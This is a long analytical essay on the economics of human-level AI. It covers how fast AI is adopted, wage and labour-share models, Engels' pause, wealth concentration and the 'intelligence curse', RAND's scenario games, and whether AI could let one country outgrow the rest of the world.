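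Usage and revenue have grown much faster than measured productivity. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* dismisses ChatGPT's rise to 100 million users in about two months, arguing that two months is too short for people to change how they work and that reaching 200 million took another year. But usage kept growing, and in October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief, and The Business Times put it above $40 billion in August 2026. That is very fast growth for a company, but $40 billion is only about 0.03% of world output.

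The guide's figure on depth of use is more telling. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor read the low use as a sign of how slowly people change their habits, but the later rise also shows that a design change can remove a delay almost at once.

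Some firms may also be slow to adopt AI because it still fails at most of what they need. In his newsletter *Import AI 464*, Jack Clark (2026) reports a test by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs in which AI systems attempted online freelance projects. They succeeded at 2.5% of the projects in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026, so a manager who declined to give such work to AI in either month was making a sensible choice. Adoption data from these years therefore reflect delays caused by both organisations and the technology. Human-level AI would remove most of the delay caused by the technology for cognitive work.

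### Whether AI could do the work of adoption

Human-level AI could help redesign the firms that adopt it, which electric motors could not do for factories. It could study how a firm works, write new procedures, connect its software and train its staff. The firm could also put off much of the redesign at first. A firm that hires ten more accountants doesn't have to reorganise around them, and AI that could learn a job as a new employee does would also fit into the existing structure. The AI would still need time to pick up unwritten knowledge, but new employees usually do that in months, and the firm would have to teach only one copy of the AI.

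The larger gains might still come later, when companies reorganize around AI. Using AI to fill existing jobs resembles the way factories first used electric motors, to turn the shafts that steam engines had driven. A company redesigned around AI could have far fewer meetings, handovers and approvals, but its managers would have to agree to give up their present roles. People whose departments would be abolished could resist for years, even if AI drafted the plan in an afternoon.

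New firms avoid that struggle. A firm that started with 0.5% of a market and doubled its share every year would have half the market in under seven years. Electric motors took more than 30 years to make the same gain in US factories. Entry is easiest in software and other online services, and harder in banking, hospitals and electricity supply, where newcomers need licences, buildings or a long record of reliability. Existing firms may also own the customer data that a newcomer's AI would need.

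| Cause of past delays | Earlier example | Effect of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Working out new methods | Layouts for factories with unit drive | Removes most of the delay |
| Unwritten knowledge | Each firm has to learn separately | Shortens it to months, if firms share their data |
| Old equipment that still works | Steam engines, shafts and belts | Little delay in office work; much in factories |
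| Proof of safety | Self-driving cars | Speeds up analysis, but not the wait for results |
| Rules and shared systems | Air traffic control | Helps to draft changes; people still have to agree |

### Regulation, liability and trust

Air traffic control still runs partly on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved knows this is expensive. The guide uses this example to show that disagreement among institutions is often the obstacle. More intelligence would help them find a solution but would not give anyone the authority to impose it. The guide also argues that earlier technologies have already made the easy parts of most work efficient, so AI tends to speed up steps that were not slowing the work down.

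Liability also delays adoption. When a doctor makes a mistake, patients and courts know whom to blame. A hospital that lets AI decide alone takes on a risk that its insurer may be unable to price. This is partly why doctors use AI widely for tasks such as transcribing notes but much less for diagnosis. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024. The Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and according to Prospect it employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would outdo them.

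Trust can grow quickly where results are frequent and easy to check. If an AI handles *n* independent cases without a serious error, its serious error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that it makes a serious error less than once in 10,000 cases therefore takes about 30,000 cases without one. A large hospital group might read that many scans in a few weeks, but learning whether the patients had done better would take years. For pension advice or bridge design, it could take decades. Regulators could accept less evidence, as they sometimes do in emergencies, and they would face more pressure to do so as the benefits of AI grew.

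AI developers and armies can use AI without waiting for wider society to adopt it. Criminals can also use it without a licence, and Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. They rely on stronger defences rather than slow diffusion to contain that danger. Their original essay leaves out military AI, which they say needs a separate analysis.

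Narayanan and Kapoor have also kept their exception for self-improving AI. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless/until there's a discontinuity", though he says he is not very worried about AI that improves itself. The guide concedes in a footnote that he and Kapoor are more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve this. A developer might then have far better AI before most firms had reorganised around the previous generation. Hospitals and courts could still take years to adopt it, but the pace of their adoption would no longer show how far the technology had advanced.

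## Work, wages and ownership

Slow adoption would give workers time to adjust, but it would not determine what they earn once machines can do most of their work. Under full automation the labour share, the part of national income that people earn by working, would probably fall towards zero. Wages could still rise if output grew by a larger factor than the labour share shrank. If output grew 20-fold while the labour share fell from 60% to 6%, workers would together earn twice as much as before.

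### From complement to competitor

A machine that takes over part of a job usually makes the rest of it more valuable. An architect whose computer draws the plans can design more buildings, so an hour of her time is worth more to clients. Once machines can also design the buildings, she has few tasks left to move to and has to compete with the machines on price.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model this process by ranking tasks according to how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines take over the easy tasks first and the demanding ones later. Suppose that machines can do a share *b* of all tasks, that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and that a machine is as productive as a person at any task it can do. With *K* machines and *L* workers, output is

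*Y* = 1 / (*b*²/*K* + (1 − *b*)²/*L*),

and the wage, which is what one more worker adds to output, is *Y*²(1 − *b*)²/*L*². With four machines for each worker, the results per worker are:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 98% |
| 55% | 3.6 | 2.6 | 73% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 42% |
| 80% or more | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |

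Wages peak when machines can do a little over half the tasks. Once machines can do 80% of tasks, there are no longer enough of them to cover all of those tasks, so employers also assign people to them, and a worker is worth exactly as much as a machine. Beyond that point the formulas stop applying and the wage stays at 1, so it reaches its lowest point while a fifth of tasks still need people.

More machines would delay the fall in wages. With nine machines per worker instead of four, the wage at 80% automation would be 3.2. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation. But at full automation, the wage in this example is 1 regardless of the number of machines.

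The simulations cover four versions of the race. Two use dates from Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate that human-level AI might be 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | Path of automation | Path of wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A constant fraction of the remaining tasks each period, without end | Rise forever |
| Baseline AGI | Complete within 20 years | Rise, then collapse before automation is complete |
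| Aggressive AGI | Complete within 5 years | Collapse as automation nears completion |
| Bout of automation | A rapid burst, then a long tail of hard tasks | Collapse, then recover as capital catches up |

A society could hold wages up by reserving some jobs, such as judge and priest, for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find in their model that enough of them would keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. Slower automation would also help workers considerably, but the economy would give up a growing fraction of its output. Average wages could hide large differences in pay, because when the model includes people with different skills, a shrinking group of "superstars" can earn ever more while most workers' pay falls sharply.

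Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise in wages a robust result but are less certain of the later collapse. Data on today's economy cannot show how productive a person would be in one where machines did everything, so two versions of the model can fit past data equally well but give different wages for that future economy.

### Wages when machines can do everything

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about pay. If AI can do a person's work with a certain amount of computing power, hiring that person frees the computing power for other uses, so the wage settles at the value of that computing power. Average wages end up higher than before human-level AI, but labour's share of income still goes to zero because computing power keeps growing while the number of people does not.

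In this model, wages depend on how hard someone's work is for AI compared with other work. If every task needed half as much computing power, each unit of computing power would produce twice as much and wages would stay the same. If only translation became easier for AI, translators' pay would fall. The result describes the average wage at the end of the process, so wages could still collapse along the way.

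Restrepo also thinks society might never automate much of today's work, which Fortune (2026) reported as the idea that most jobs are not important enough to replace. But in the model, people keep this work because so many of them are available to do it that their wages are too low to justify using a computer instead.

Computing power could be scarce for some years after human-level AI arrives. Trammell and Korinek cite figures suggesting that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, if AI software were as efficient as the brain. That capacity has doubled about every ten months. At that rate, matching the world's workforce of roughly 4 billion would take about seven years. This assumes that a brain performs 10^15 operations a second. Restrepo cites estimates as high as 10^18, which would add about eight years. Workers might keep much of their bargaining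 power during such a shortage, even if a program could do any of their jobs.

Whether wages rise after that depends on how closely machines resemble people as workers. If machines are good but imperfect substitutes, and only machines improve, Trammell and Korinek's equations make wages proportional to

output^(1/σ),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between machines and people. With an elasticity of 2, a hundredfold rise in output raises wages tenfold, while a labour share of 60% falls to 6%. With an elasticity of 5, wages rise only 2.5-fold and the labour share falls to 1.5%. If substitution is perfect, wages do not rise at all unless technology also makes people more productive. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of robots to immigration. Newcomers with different skills from the existing population raise its total wages, though some occupations lose, while newcomers with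 identical skills leave wages unchanged once investors have built enough equipment for everyone.

Wages could fall if investors move money out of equipment that people use and into robots. If capital earns a third of income in the part of the economy that employs people, technology there would have to improve more than half as fast as robots do to keep wages from falling.

The other is a shortage of land and natural resources. If these always earned 5% of income, the effect would be small. Even if AI were a perfect substitute for human workers, a hundredfold rise in output would lower wages by only about a fifth, and wages would still rise if the elasticity of substitution between the two were below 20. The risk to wages is greater if resources become so scarce that their owners take a growing share of income. AI can also keep getting cheaper to run, so competition could push pay below what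 a person needs to live. The researcher Matthew Barnett puts the chance of that at roughly one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125. These are personal guesses about wages alone, so people with other income could still live well.

### The Engels' pause

British workers waited decades for much of the benefit of industrialisation. In 1845 Friedrich Engels described the misery of factory towns in a country that was growing richer, and the economic historian Robert Allen named the episode after him. Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, reports that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. His yearly growth rates show when the gap opened and closed:

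| Period | Output per worker | Part due to more capital per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.11 points | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.13 points | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.37 points | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 0.30 points | 1.61% |

The labour share fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth, then recovered by 1900. Profits rose from 20% of national income to more than 40%. Allen attributes these changes to new technology, which greatly increased the demand for capital. Capital was scarce, so its owners earned high returns, and they saved and invested much of this income. Once the stock of capital had caught up with the technology, wages began to rise with productivity.

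Historians disagree about whether the pause happened. Gregory Clark estimates that wages grew faster and output more slowly than in Allen's figures, so manual workers gained more than the average person did. Allen finds neither of Clark's series convincing. The disagreement matters a good deal for profits, because Allen calculates them by subtracting wages and rent from national income, so any error in the wage estimates causes an error of the same size in profits.

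Other historians accept the pause in wage growth but blame bad luck. Bad harvests and the Napoleonic Wars made food expensive, the Corn Laws kept it expensive until 1846, and cheap American grain raised real wages after 1870. Allen replies that a simple model of technology and saving reproduces the main trends without these events. That shows his explanation is sufficient, but food prices could still account for part of the pause.

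The pause in British wage growth is good evidence that a technology can enrich a country for a generation before most workers benefit, but poor evidence that wages would recover after human-level AI. British wages recovered because the new factories and railways still needed people, so workers became scarce again as capital grew. This resembles Korinek and Suh's scenario of a bout of automation, in which a long tail of human tasks remains. If machines could do those tasks too, further investment would add machines that compete with workers instead of creating jobs for them.

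### Early effects on jobs

Young office workers may be the first to lose out. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect companies to stop hiring for junior posts, because that saves money without the bad publicity of layoffs, and then to cut increasingly senior staff as AI improves. Evidence from 2026 fits the first step. In August, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though they found no widespread displacement.

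Remote work could produce a similar pattern. Jobs done on a screen are easier both for AI to do and for employees to do from home, and companies may be reluctant to train beginners they rarely meet. Comparing jobs that are equally easy to do remotely but differ in their exposure to AI would help separate the two causes. Timing would also help, since remote work spread in 2020, well before AI could do much office work.

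Graduate unemployment is a weak test of either explanation. Suppose a fifth of young graduates work in highly exposed jobs and 19% of those jobs disappear, affecting about 4% of young graduates. If three-quarters of those affected find other work, the unemployment rate for young graduates rises by only about one percentage point, which an ordinary change in the economy could hide. Steady graduate unemployment would therefore rule out mass displacement but not a serious loss of good first jobs.

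Broader studies have found mixed effects. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) reviews research on AI and jobs, including a 2025 study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found rapid adoption of chatbots but little effect on earnings or recorded hours. Before generative AI, European occupations more exposed to AI gained employment, mostly in skilled work, while US areas where firms adopted more AI lost jobs. Experiments on writing and customer support found that AI helped the least experienced workers most, which might make beginners more attractive to employers or let companies manage with fewer of them. None of these studies covers AI that can do a whole job, so at best they describe the rising part of the wage curve.

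### Who owns the machines

If wages become a small part of income, most people's prospects will depend on what they own or what others give them. Drago and Laine think that people who are rich when AI replaces labour will keep a permanent advantage. Talent is hard to buy today because outstanding people are rare, hard for investors to recognise, and often more interested in their work than in pay. Anyone with enough computers could copy an outstanding AI, so an investor could fund hundreds of companies without finding a human founder, and poor but gifted people would lose their main route to wealth.

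Compounding could widen the wealth gap. Trammell and Korinek note that people who live mainly on wages save a smaller fraction of their income than those who live on capital. Suppose two owners start with equal fortunes, and one reinvests 90% of the return while the other reinvests half. At a 5% return, the first is about one and a half times as rich as the second after 20 years. At 20%, the first is about four times as rich. Faster growth therefore magnifies the effect of differences in saving, and someone who starts with no wealth and earns no wage has nothing to invest.

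Governments could tax these fortunes. If output grew tenfold, a tax that raised 6% of it would bring in as much as all the wages people earn today, assuming a labour share of 60%. The difficulty is political. Drago and Laine cite *The Great Leveler*, Walter Scheidel's history of inequality, which attributes all large past reductions in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse or plague. They also expect governments to court the owners of capital while countries compete over AI. Yet the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho argues that rich countries built their welfare states to avert revolutions. On that account, redistribution requires only a credible threat of catastrophe. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), he nevertheless fears that AI would remove the reasons for such redistribution.

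New scarcities might also change who is richest. Ruan lists land, energy, minerals, human attention and status goods among the things that could stay scarce. Korinek and Suh expect computing power to earn very high returns at first but perhaps only ordinary ones after enough investment, though that could take a long time. If land or energy became the main bottleneck, the founder of an AI company could lose wealth relative to someone who owned a desert suitable for solar power. This possibility weakens the claim that present owners will keep their lead, but it would do little for people who own neither AI companies nor scarce resources.

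### States that no longer need workers

Drago and Laine argue that governments spend money on their people because schools, roads and fair courts make citizens more productive, which raises tax revenue, and because citizens can vote out or threaten a government that neglects them. If AI companies provided most of the revenue, educating people would bring the state little return. Drago and Laine call this the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse that afflicts many countries rich in oil or minerals.

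Outcomes for citizens vary widely among oil states. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had long-serving autocrats who took power in the 1970s, when the countries were very poor. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare when they think their survival depends on it.

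Democracy also protects people if it is established before the resource wealth arrives. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies avoided the damage. Norway was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil, and its national fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. The poverty of the Democratic Republic of Congo, another of their examples, is weaker evidence of what governments do with the revenue they receive, because the country's $24 trillion of minerals are still mostly in the ground and it has suffered long wars.

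The record of oil states counts against the idea that a state neglects its people whenever it can live without their taxes. The United States and other democracies that develop AI would begin with institutions closer to Norway's than to Equatorial Guinea's. But oil, unlike advanced AI, cannot replace soldiers, police or officials. Oil states are therefore fairly good evidence of how a state behaves when it doesn't need taxpayers, but almost no evidence of how it would behave if it didn't need soldiers and officials either.

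Drago and Laine add that a country which paid everyone a basic income could fall behind rivals that invested the money. The gap may be modest. In the earlier example of an economy that saves 30% of its output and grows by 31% a year, diverting 1% of output from investment to citizens would slow growth to 29.8%. A rival that started at the same size and diverted nothing would be about 10% larger after ten years. By then, 1% of the first country's output would equal about 14% of its output today. A government that wanted to support its people could therefore afford to, though its economy would grow somewhat more slowly than its rivals'.

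### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose influence without any ruler deciding to abandon them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies and states serve human interests both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they depend on human labour and thought. As AI replaces that labour and thought, the dependence disappears and people's ability to steer may weaken. The paper contends that this could disempower humanity permanently, even if AI improved gradually and no system tried to seize control.

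Carvalho describes a similar scenario, in which owners and workers no longer depend on each other, as unlikely but catastrophic. He adds that people who expect AI to outperform them may stop learning difficult skills. Their abilities would then decline as AI improved, and machines could take over even work in which people once had an advantage.

Political influence doesn't depend only on economic usefulness. Most pensioners do little paid work, yet they receive a large part of public spending in rich democracies because they vote and because others sympathise with them. Their example doesn't show that a whole population could live this way, since today's pensioners paid taxes earlier and have working relatives who expect the same treatment.

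A slow loss of influence would also give voters time to object. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, points out that accounts of this kind assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. That assumption needs defending, because angry voters could restrict AI or tax its owners long before losing their own power. The danger is greatest if each step looks harmless and brings an immediate benefit, so that people object only after officials, courts and armies depend on AI. A small group could also use AI to seize power suddenly, leaving voters no time to object.

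### RAND's scenario games

RAND, a US research organisation, ran 26 tabletop games between April 2025 and May 2026 in which players responded to an economic or social crisis caused by human-level AI. *Infinite Potential* (RAND, 2026) reports on the games. The players came from the United States, Europe and Asia, and included former officials, business and civil-society leaders, AI policy experts and researchers. Games typically had 10 to 16 players and lasted two hours.

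In nearly every game, players warned that AI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining schemes and unemployment systems could respond, and that income tax revenue would shrink just as more people needed support. They also worried that a few AI companies could resist oversight and capture the political process. No group found a good answer to competition with China, because adopting AI faster could worsen unrest at home, while adopting it more slowly could weaken the economic and political position of the United States.

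RAND recommends monitoring the labour market in real time and authorising emergency spending in advance, so that it begins automatically once job losses pass a set level. It also proposes testing basic income and shorter working weeks before a crisis, and international agreements on taxing AI so that capital does not move abroad.

The games don't measure how likely such a crisis is, because the designers built it into the scenario. The 26 games also aren't independent findings, since players with similar backgrounds faced similar prompts. Players had only two hours and could not observe how real companies or voters would react to their decisions. RAND staff used an internal AI tool to combine the notes and then checked the results, a process that may have hidden disagreements between groups. The games are more useful for testing existing plans. The tax problem, for instance, follows arithmetically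 from a fall in employment, and a government can prepare for it without knowing when human-level AI will arrive.

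## Economic gaps between countries

Industrialisation made some countries much richer than others, a process historians call the Great Divergence. Human-level AI could have a similar effect if its benefits went mainly to the few countries that own most of the computers that run it. It could also narrow the gaps, since a program that gives good medical or engineering advice is most useful where doctors and engineers are scarce.

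### The Great Divergence

The economist Angus Maddison spent decades reconstructing the size of past economies. Maddison's *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003) gives these shares of world output, in per cent:

| | 1700 | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 | 1950 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 22.3 | 32.9 | 17.1 | 8.8 | 4.5 | 12.3 |
| India | 24.4 | 16.0 | 12.1 | 7.5 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Western Europe | 21.9 | 23.0 | 33.0 | 33.0 | 26.2 | 20.3 |
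| of which United Kingdom | 2.9 | 5.2 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| United States | 0.1 | 1.8 | 8.8 | 18.9 | 27.3 | 21.4 |

China and India produced almost half of the world's output in 1820 and less than a tenth in 1950. Over that period, India's output doubled and China's rose by about 5%, but world output rose almost eightfold.

The United States gained the most. Its output grew 116-fold between 1820 and 1950. Its population grew 15-fold and its output per person almost eightfold, so population growth contributed more than productivity growth. It is the closest parallel in the table to an economy that can build its own workers.

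Gaps in income per person widened too. In *GDP per capita since 1820*, Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden (2014) estimate that the richest countries were about five times as wealthy as the poorest in 1820 and more than thirty times in 1950. The divergence probably began earlier. Maddison warns that figures from before 1820 involve more conjecture, but in *Accounting for the Great Divergence*, Broadberry reviews newer national accounts that place the split in living standards between Europe and Asia in the eighteenth century, before steam power added much to growth.

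The First Opium War of 1839–1842 is the standard example of new industrial technology giving a country military dominance. Britain sent a fleet after China tried to stop British merchants from selling opium. British steamships could tow warships up Chinese rivers against wind and current, and Chinese junks and shore guns could not stop them. In the Treaty of Nanjing, China gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and paid a large indemnity. Yet China's economy was still about four times as large as Britain's when the war began, assuming both had grown at Maddison's average rates since 1820. Britain did not overtake China in total output until after 1913. A country that led in AI might likewise be able to defeat larger economies long before its own share of world output was large enough to cause alarm.

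### How one country could outgrow the rest

Suppose a country produces 25% of world output and grows at 30% a year, while everyone else grows at 3%. After *t* years, the ratio of its output to everyone else's is

(1/3) · (1.30/1.03)^*t*.

The ratio of the leader's output to the rest of the world's reaches 1 after 4.7 years, when the leader produces half of world output. It reaches 9 after about 14 years, when the leader produces 90%. By then, the leader produces 41 times as much as at the start, and the rest of the world produces one and a half times as much.

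The leader's eventual share depends on how long the difference in growth rates lasts. If the others also reached 30% growth after two years, the leader's share would stop rising at 35%. If they took five years, it would stop at 52%, and if they took ten, at 77%.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, describes a way for the gap to keep widening even if everyone has the same technology. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he calls speculative, he assumes that output can buy more AI workers, so larger economies grow faster. His equation is

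*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's initial output and *k* is a constant. The growth rate is *k* times current output, so a country twice as large grows twice as fast. By the time the larger one reaches infinite output in this equation, a country that started at half its size has only doubled.

No economy will reach infinite output, but accelerating growth can still greatly widen the gap between countries, because a lead of a fixed number of years becomes a larger gap in output as growth speeds up. Suppose two countries follow the same accelerating path and one is 50% larger. At 3% growth, it is about 14 years ahead. If it is still 14 years ahead when output doubles every two years, it will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large.

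Davidson thinks a country could gain a decisive advantage this way without attacking anyone. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace replied that the US economy is already about 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate a state that has nuclear weapons.

### Trade and the 50% threshold

Countries that trade with one another grow more like a single large economy. In Davidson's equation, if every country obtained the same AI at once and the United States, with 25% of world output, refused to trade, it would fall behind the other 75%. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

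Davidson considers it quite plausible that a lead in AI would take the United States past that point. He writes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. But a footnote in the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* dates that eightfold rise to 1500–1900. In Maddison's figures, Britain's share only tripled between 1700 and 1870. If US output tripled relative to everyone else's, the country would have exactly half of world output, so the precedent is much weaker than the eightfold figure suggests.

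A group of allies could pass the threshold sooner. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5% of world output. If any one of them left, the group would fall below half. Members might also fear setting a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal economies could abandon the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology, or binding commitments that AI helps to enforce, might overcome this fear.

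Leaving the trading system would also damage a country's economy, because no country makes everything it needs. Only the Dutch company ASML, for instance, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third. An economy that doubled every year would recover from that in about 19 months, so a government determined to dominate might accept the loss. But his example assumes equal damage on both sides, and a country cut off from chipmaking equipment could lose its AI advantage as well as output. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter expects a superintelligent AI to replace ASML's machines in less than six months. Davidson doubts it, since much of ASML's knowledge is in employees' heads and its factories contain many years of its suppliers' work.

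### Copying

Davidson is fairly convinced by one objection to his own argument, which is that followers can copy technology the leader has to discover. Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States for decades this way. Even OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model, made similar systems easier to build, because it included a graph showing how performance improved with computing power. Customers can train their own models on the answers of an AI they pay to use, and engineers can take apart any robot they can buy.

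Governments have tried to stop such copying before. Britain banned artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843. But Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States in 1789 and reproduced the machines largely from memory.

A ban would also hurt the imposing country's own companies, which would lose foreign customers to rivals. Davidson therefore concludes that the leader could outgrow everyone else only through a large and well-coordinated effort to block copying. He thinks a US-led group that extended today's controls on chip exports to authoritarian countries is most likely to make that effort. A small faction that had seized power with the help of obedient AI might also try.

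His critics reply that people might be unable to reverse-engineer products designed by a superintelligence. That would matter only if lagging countries had no comparable AI to help them, so the disagreement is largely about how far behind those countries would be.

### Foreign factories, land and energy

Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so Davidson expects that if American companies led in AI, they would earn the most by selling AI services abroad. An American AI might direct workers in Germany who use existing machines to build robots, which would then build more robots there. Most of the new industry would end up outside the United States.

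If several AI companies competed, the German manufacturers might keep most of the gains, whereas a single AI company could charge monopoly prices, so location does not determine who gets the profits. One reader objected that European traders also competed after 1500, but the people in America, Africa and Asia who supplied labour and raw materials did not capture most of the gains. Europeans often used force to secure favourable terms of trade, so the comparison applies only if AI also gives its owners military power.

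American companies could try to buy the foreign factories, but Davidson puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion of machinery able to copy itself would exceed that total after nine doublings. This would take nine months if the machinery doubled every month, but nine years at the yearly doubling Davidson expects soon after human-level AI. By then, others would probably have such machinery too.

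Land and energy would limit the later stages of growth more than the early ones. Suppose the leading country starts with a quarter of the world's energy use, and its energy use per unit of output stays the same. It would have to grow about 3.5-fold to reach half of world output, and 41-fold to reach 90%. The earlier estimate was that a hundredfold increase in world energy use would require solar panels on a quarter of all land. At that rate, the leader would need panels on an area equal to less than 4% of the United States to reach half of world output, and about 40% to reach a 90% share. A large country could therefore reach half of world output using its own land, but a small one would soon have to build at sea or pay to use deserts in other countries.

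Expanding into space could remove that limit. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and Davidson suggests that a country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by claiming resources elsewhere in the solar system. A country with 90% of world output might take 90% of those resources and keep them after others had caught up in technology. Davidson leaves open whether the advantage of arriving first is large enough for a country with 60% of output to take nearly everything.

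### Leading industries or wide diffusion

Scholars of international politics disagree about how a new technology changes the ranking of countries. One view is that the state that dominates the most important new industry earns high profits and pulls ahead. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues instead that the advantage goes to the state that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy. According to the Elliott School's summary of his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, institutions that help a whole economy adapt matter more than introducing an innovation first.

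Ding tests the theory on three industrial revolutions. In the first, he attributes Britain's rise more to its large supply of practical mechanics, who brought machinery into many trades, than to its dominance in cotton. In the second, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across manufacturing. In the third, Japan took large shares of the markets for consumer electronics and memory chips but never overtook the United States, though many people in the 1980s expected it to. Ding attributes this to the wider use of computers in the United States and to the universities that trained people to work with them.

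Most of the difference between American and German economic growth from 1870 to 1913 came from population growth. In Maddison's figures, the US share of world output rose from 8.8% to 18.9% and Germany's from 6.5% to 8.7%, but output per person grew 2.2-fold in the United States and 2.0-fold in Germany. The American case is therefore less clear than it looks, and Japan is a better example because it led in the industries that were expected to decide the outcome.

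For AI, Ding's theory implies that a lead of a few months in the best models would matter less than the number of engineers who can apply AI in ordinary firms. He concludes that the United States is currently better placed than China to train them. Human-level AI could weaken that conclusion because it could do much of the engineering itself. A country short of skilled people could then get those skills from AI if it had the computers to run it or a seller willing to deal with it. Control of the leading industry would therefore matter in a way it did not in Ding's cases, because a company can cut off foreign customers who use AI in its data centres, whereas Britain could not switch off steam engines it had already exported.

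### Who holds the computing power in 2026

The United States has a much larger share of AI computing power than of world output. Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the country had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance, and China had 15%. Germany, Japan and France, once prominent in supercomputing, now have marginal shares. The computing power used to train leading models is even more concentrated. A chart that Dror Poleg drew from Epoch's data in August 2026 attributes nearly all of it to the United States and China.

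Estimates of China's share vary with the measure. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts it at about 11%, based on the electrical power the chips use, and assumes it will reach 15% by 2031. It projects around 5% for Europe and around 11% for the remaining countries by then, which would leave the United States with about 69%.

Ownership of AI computing power is also concentrated. Epoch AI found that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They keep some of it in data centres abroad. A government that seized one would gain working computers but still depend on foreign suppliers for the next generation of chips. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading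 data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, so that no single actor can gain too much power.

A fivefold lead in computing power would not last long in an open market. Stanford HAI reports that the world's stock of computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and a country whose stock grew at that rate would increase it fivefold in about 16 months. US export controls could make the gap last much longer. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, although it has changed the rules several times. China's Huawei makes AI chips, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's 2026 production will provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. By 2028 the figure could be about 1% if Huawei cannot obtain foreign memory chips.

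Some chips reach China despite export controls. Epoch reported in September 2026 that trade data are consistent with smugglers having moved more than $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. If each chip cost $30,000 and matched Nvidia's H100, a common unit of AI computing power, that would be about 100,000 chips. The world's stock of AI chips is equivalent to 17.1 million H100s, so smuggling on this scale would help individual Chinese companies but would barely change the balance of computing power between countries.

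### The lag of open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. On Epoch's measure, the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best models overall. This short lag is good evidence that knowledge of how to build AI spreads quickly. It also means a government can run fairly advanced AI on its own soil even if its country has no leading AI company, without fear that a foreign supplier will withdraw it.

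The economic value of a four-month lead depends on the pace of growth. If two economies followed the same path four months apart and output doubled every year, the leader's economy would be 26% larger. If output doubled every month, it would be 16 times as large. If an intelligence explosion made AI progress ten times as fast, four months would bring more than three years of progress at the old rate.

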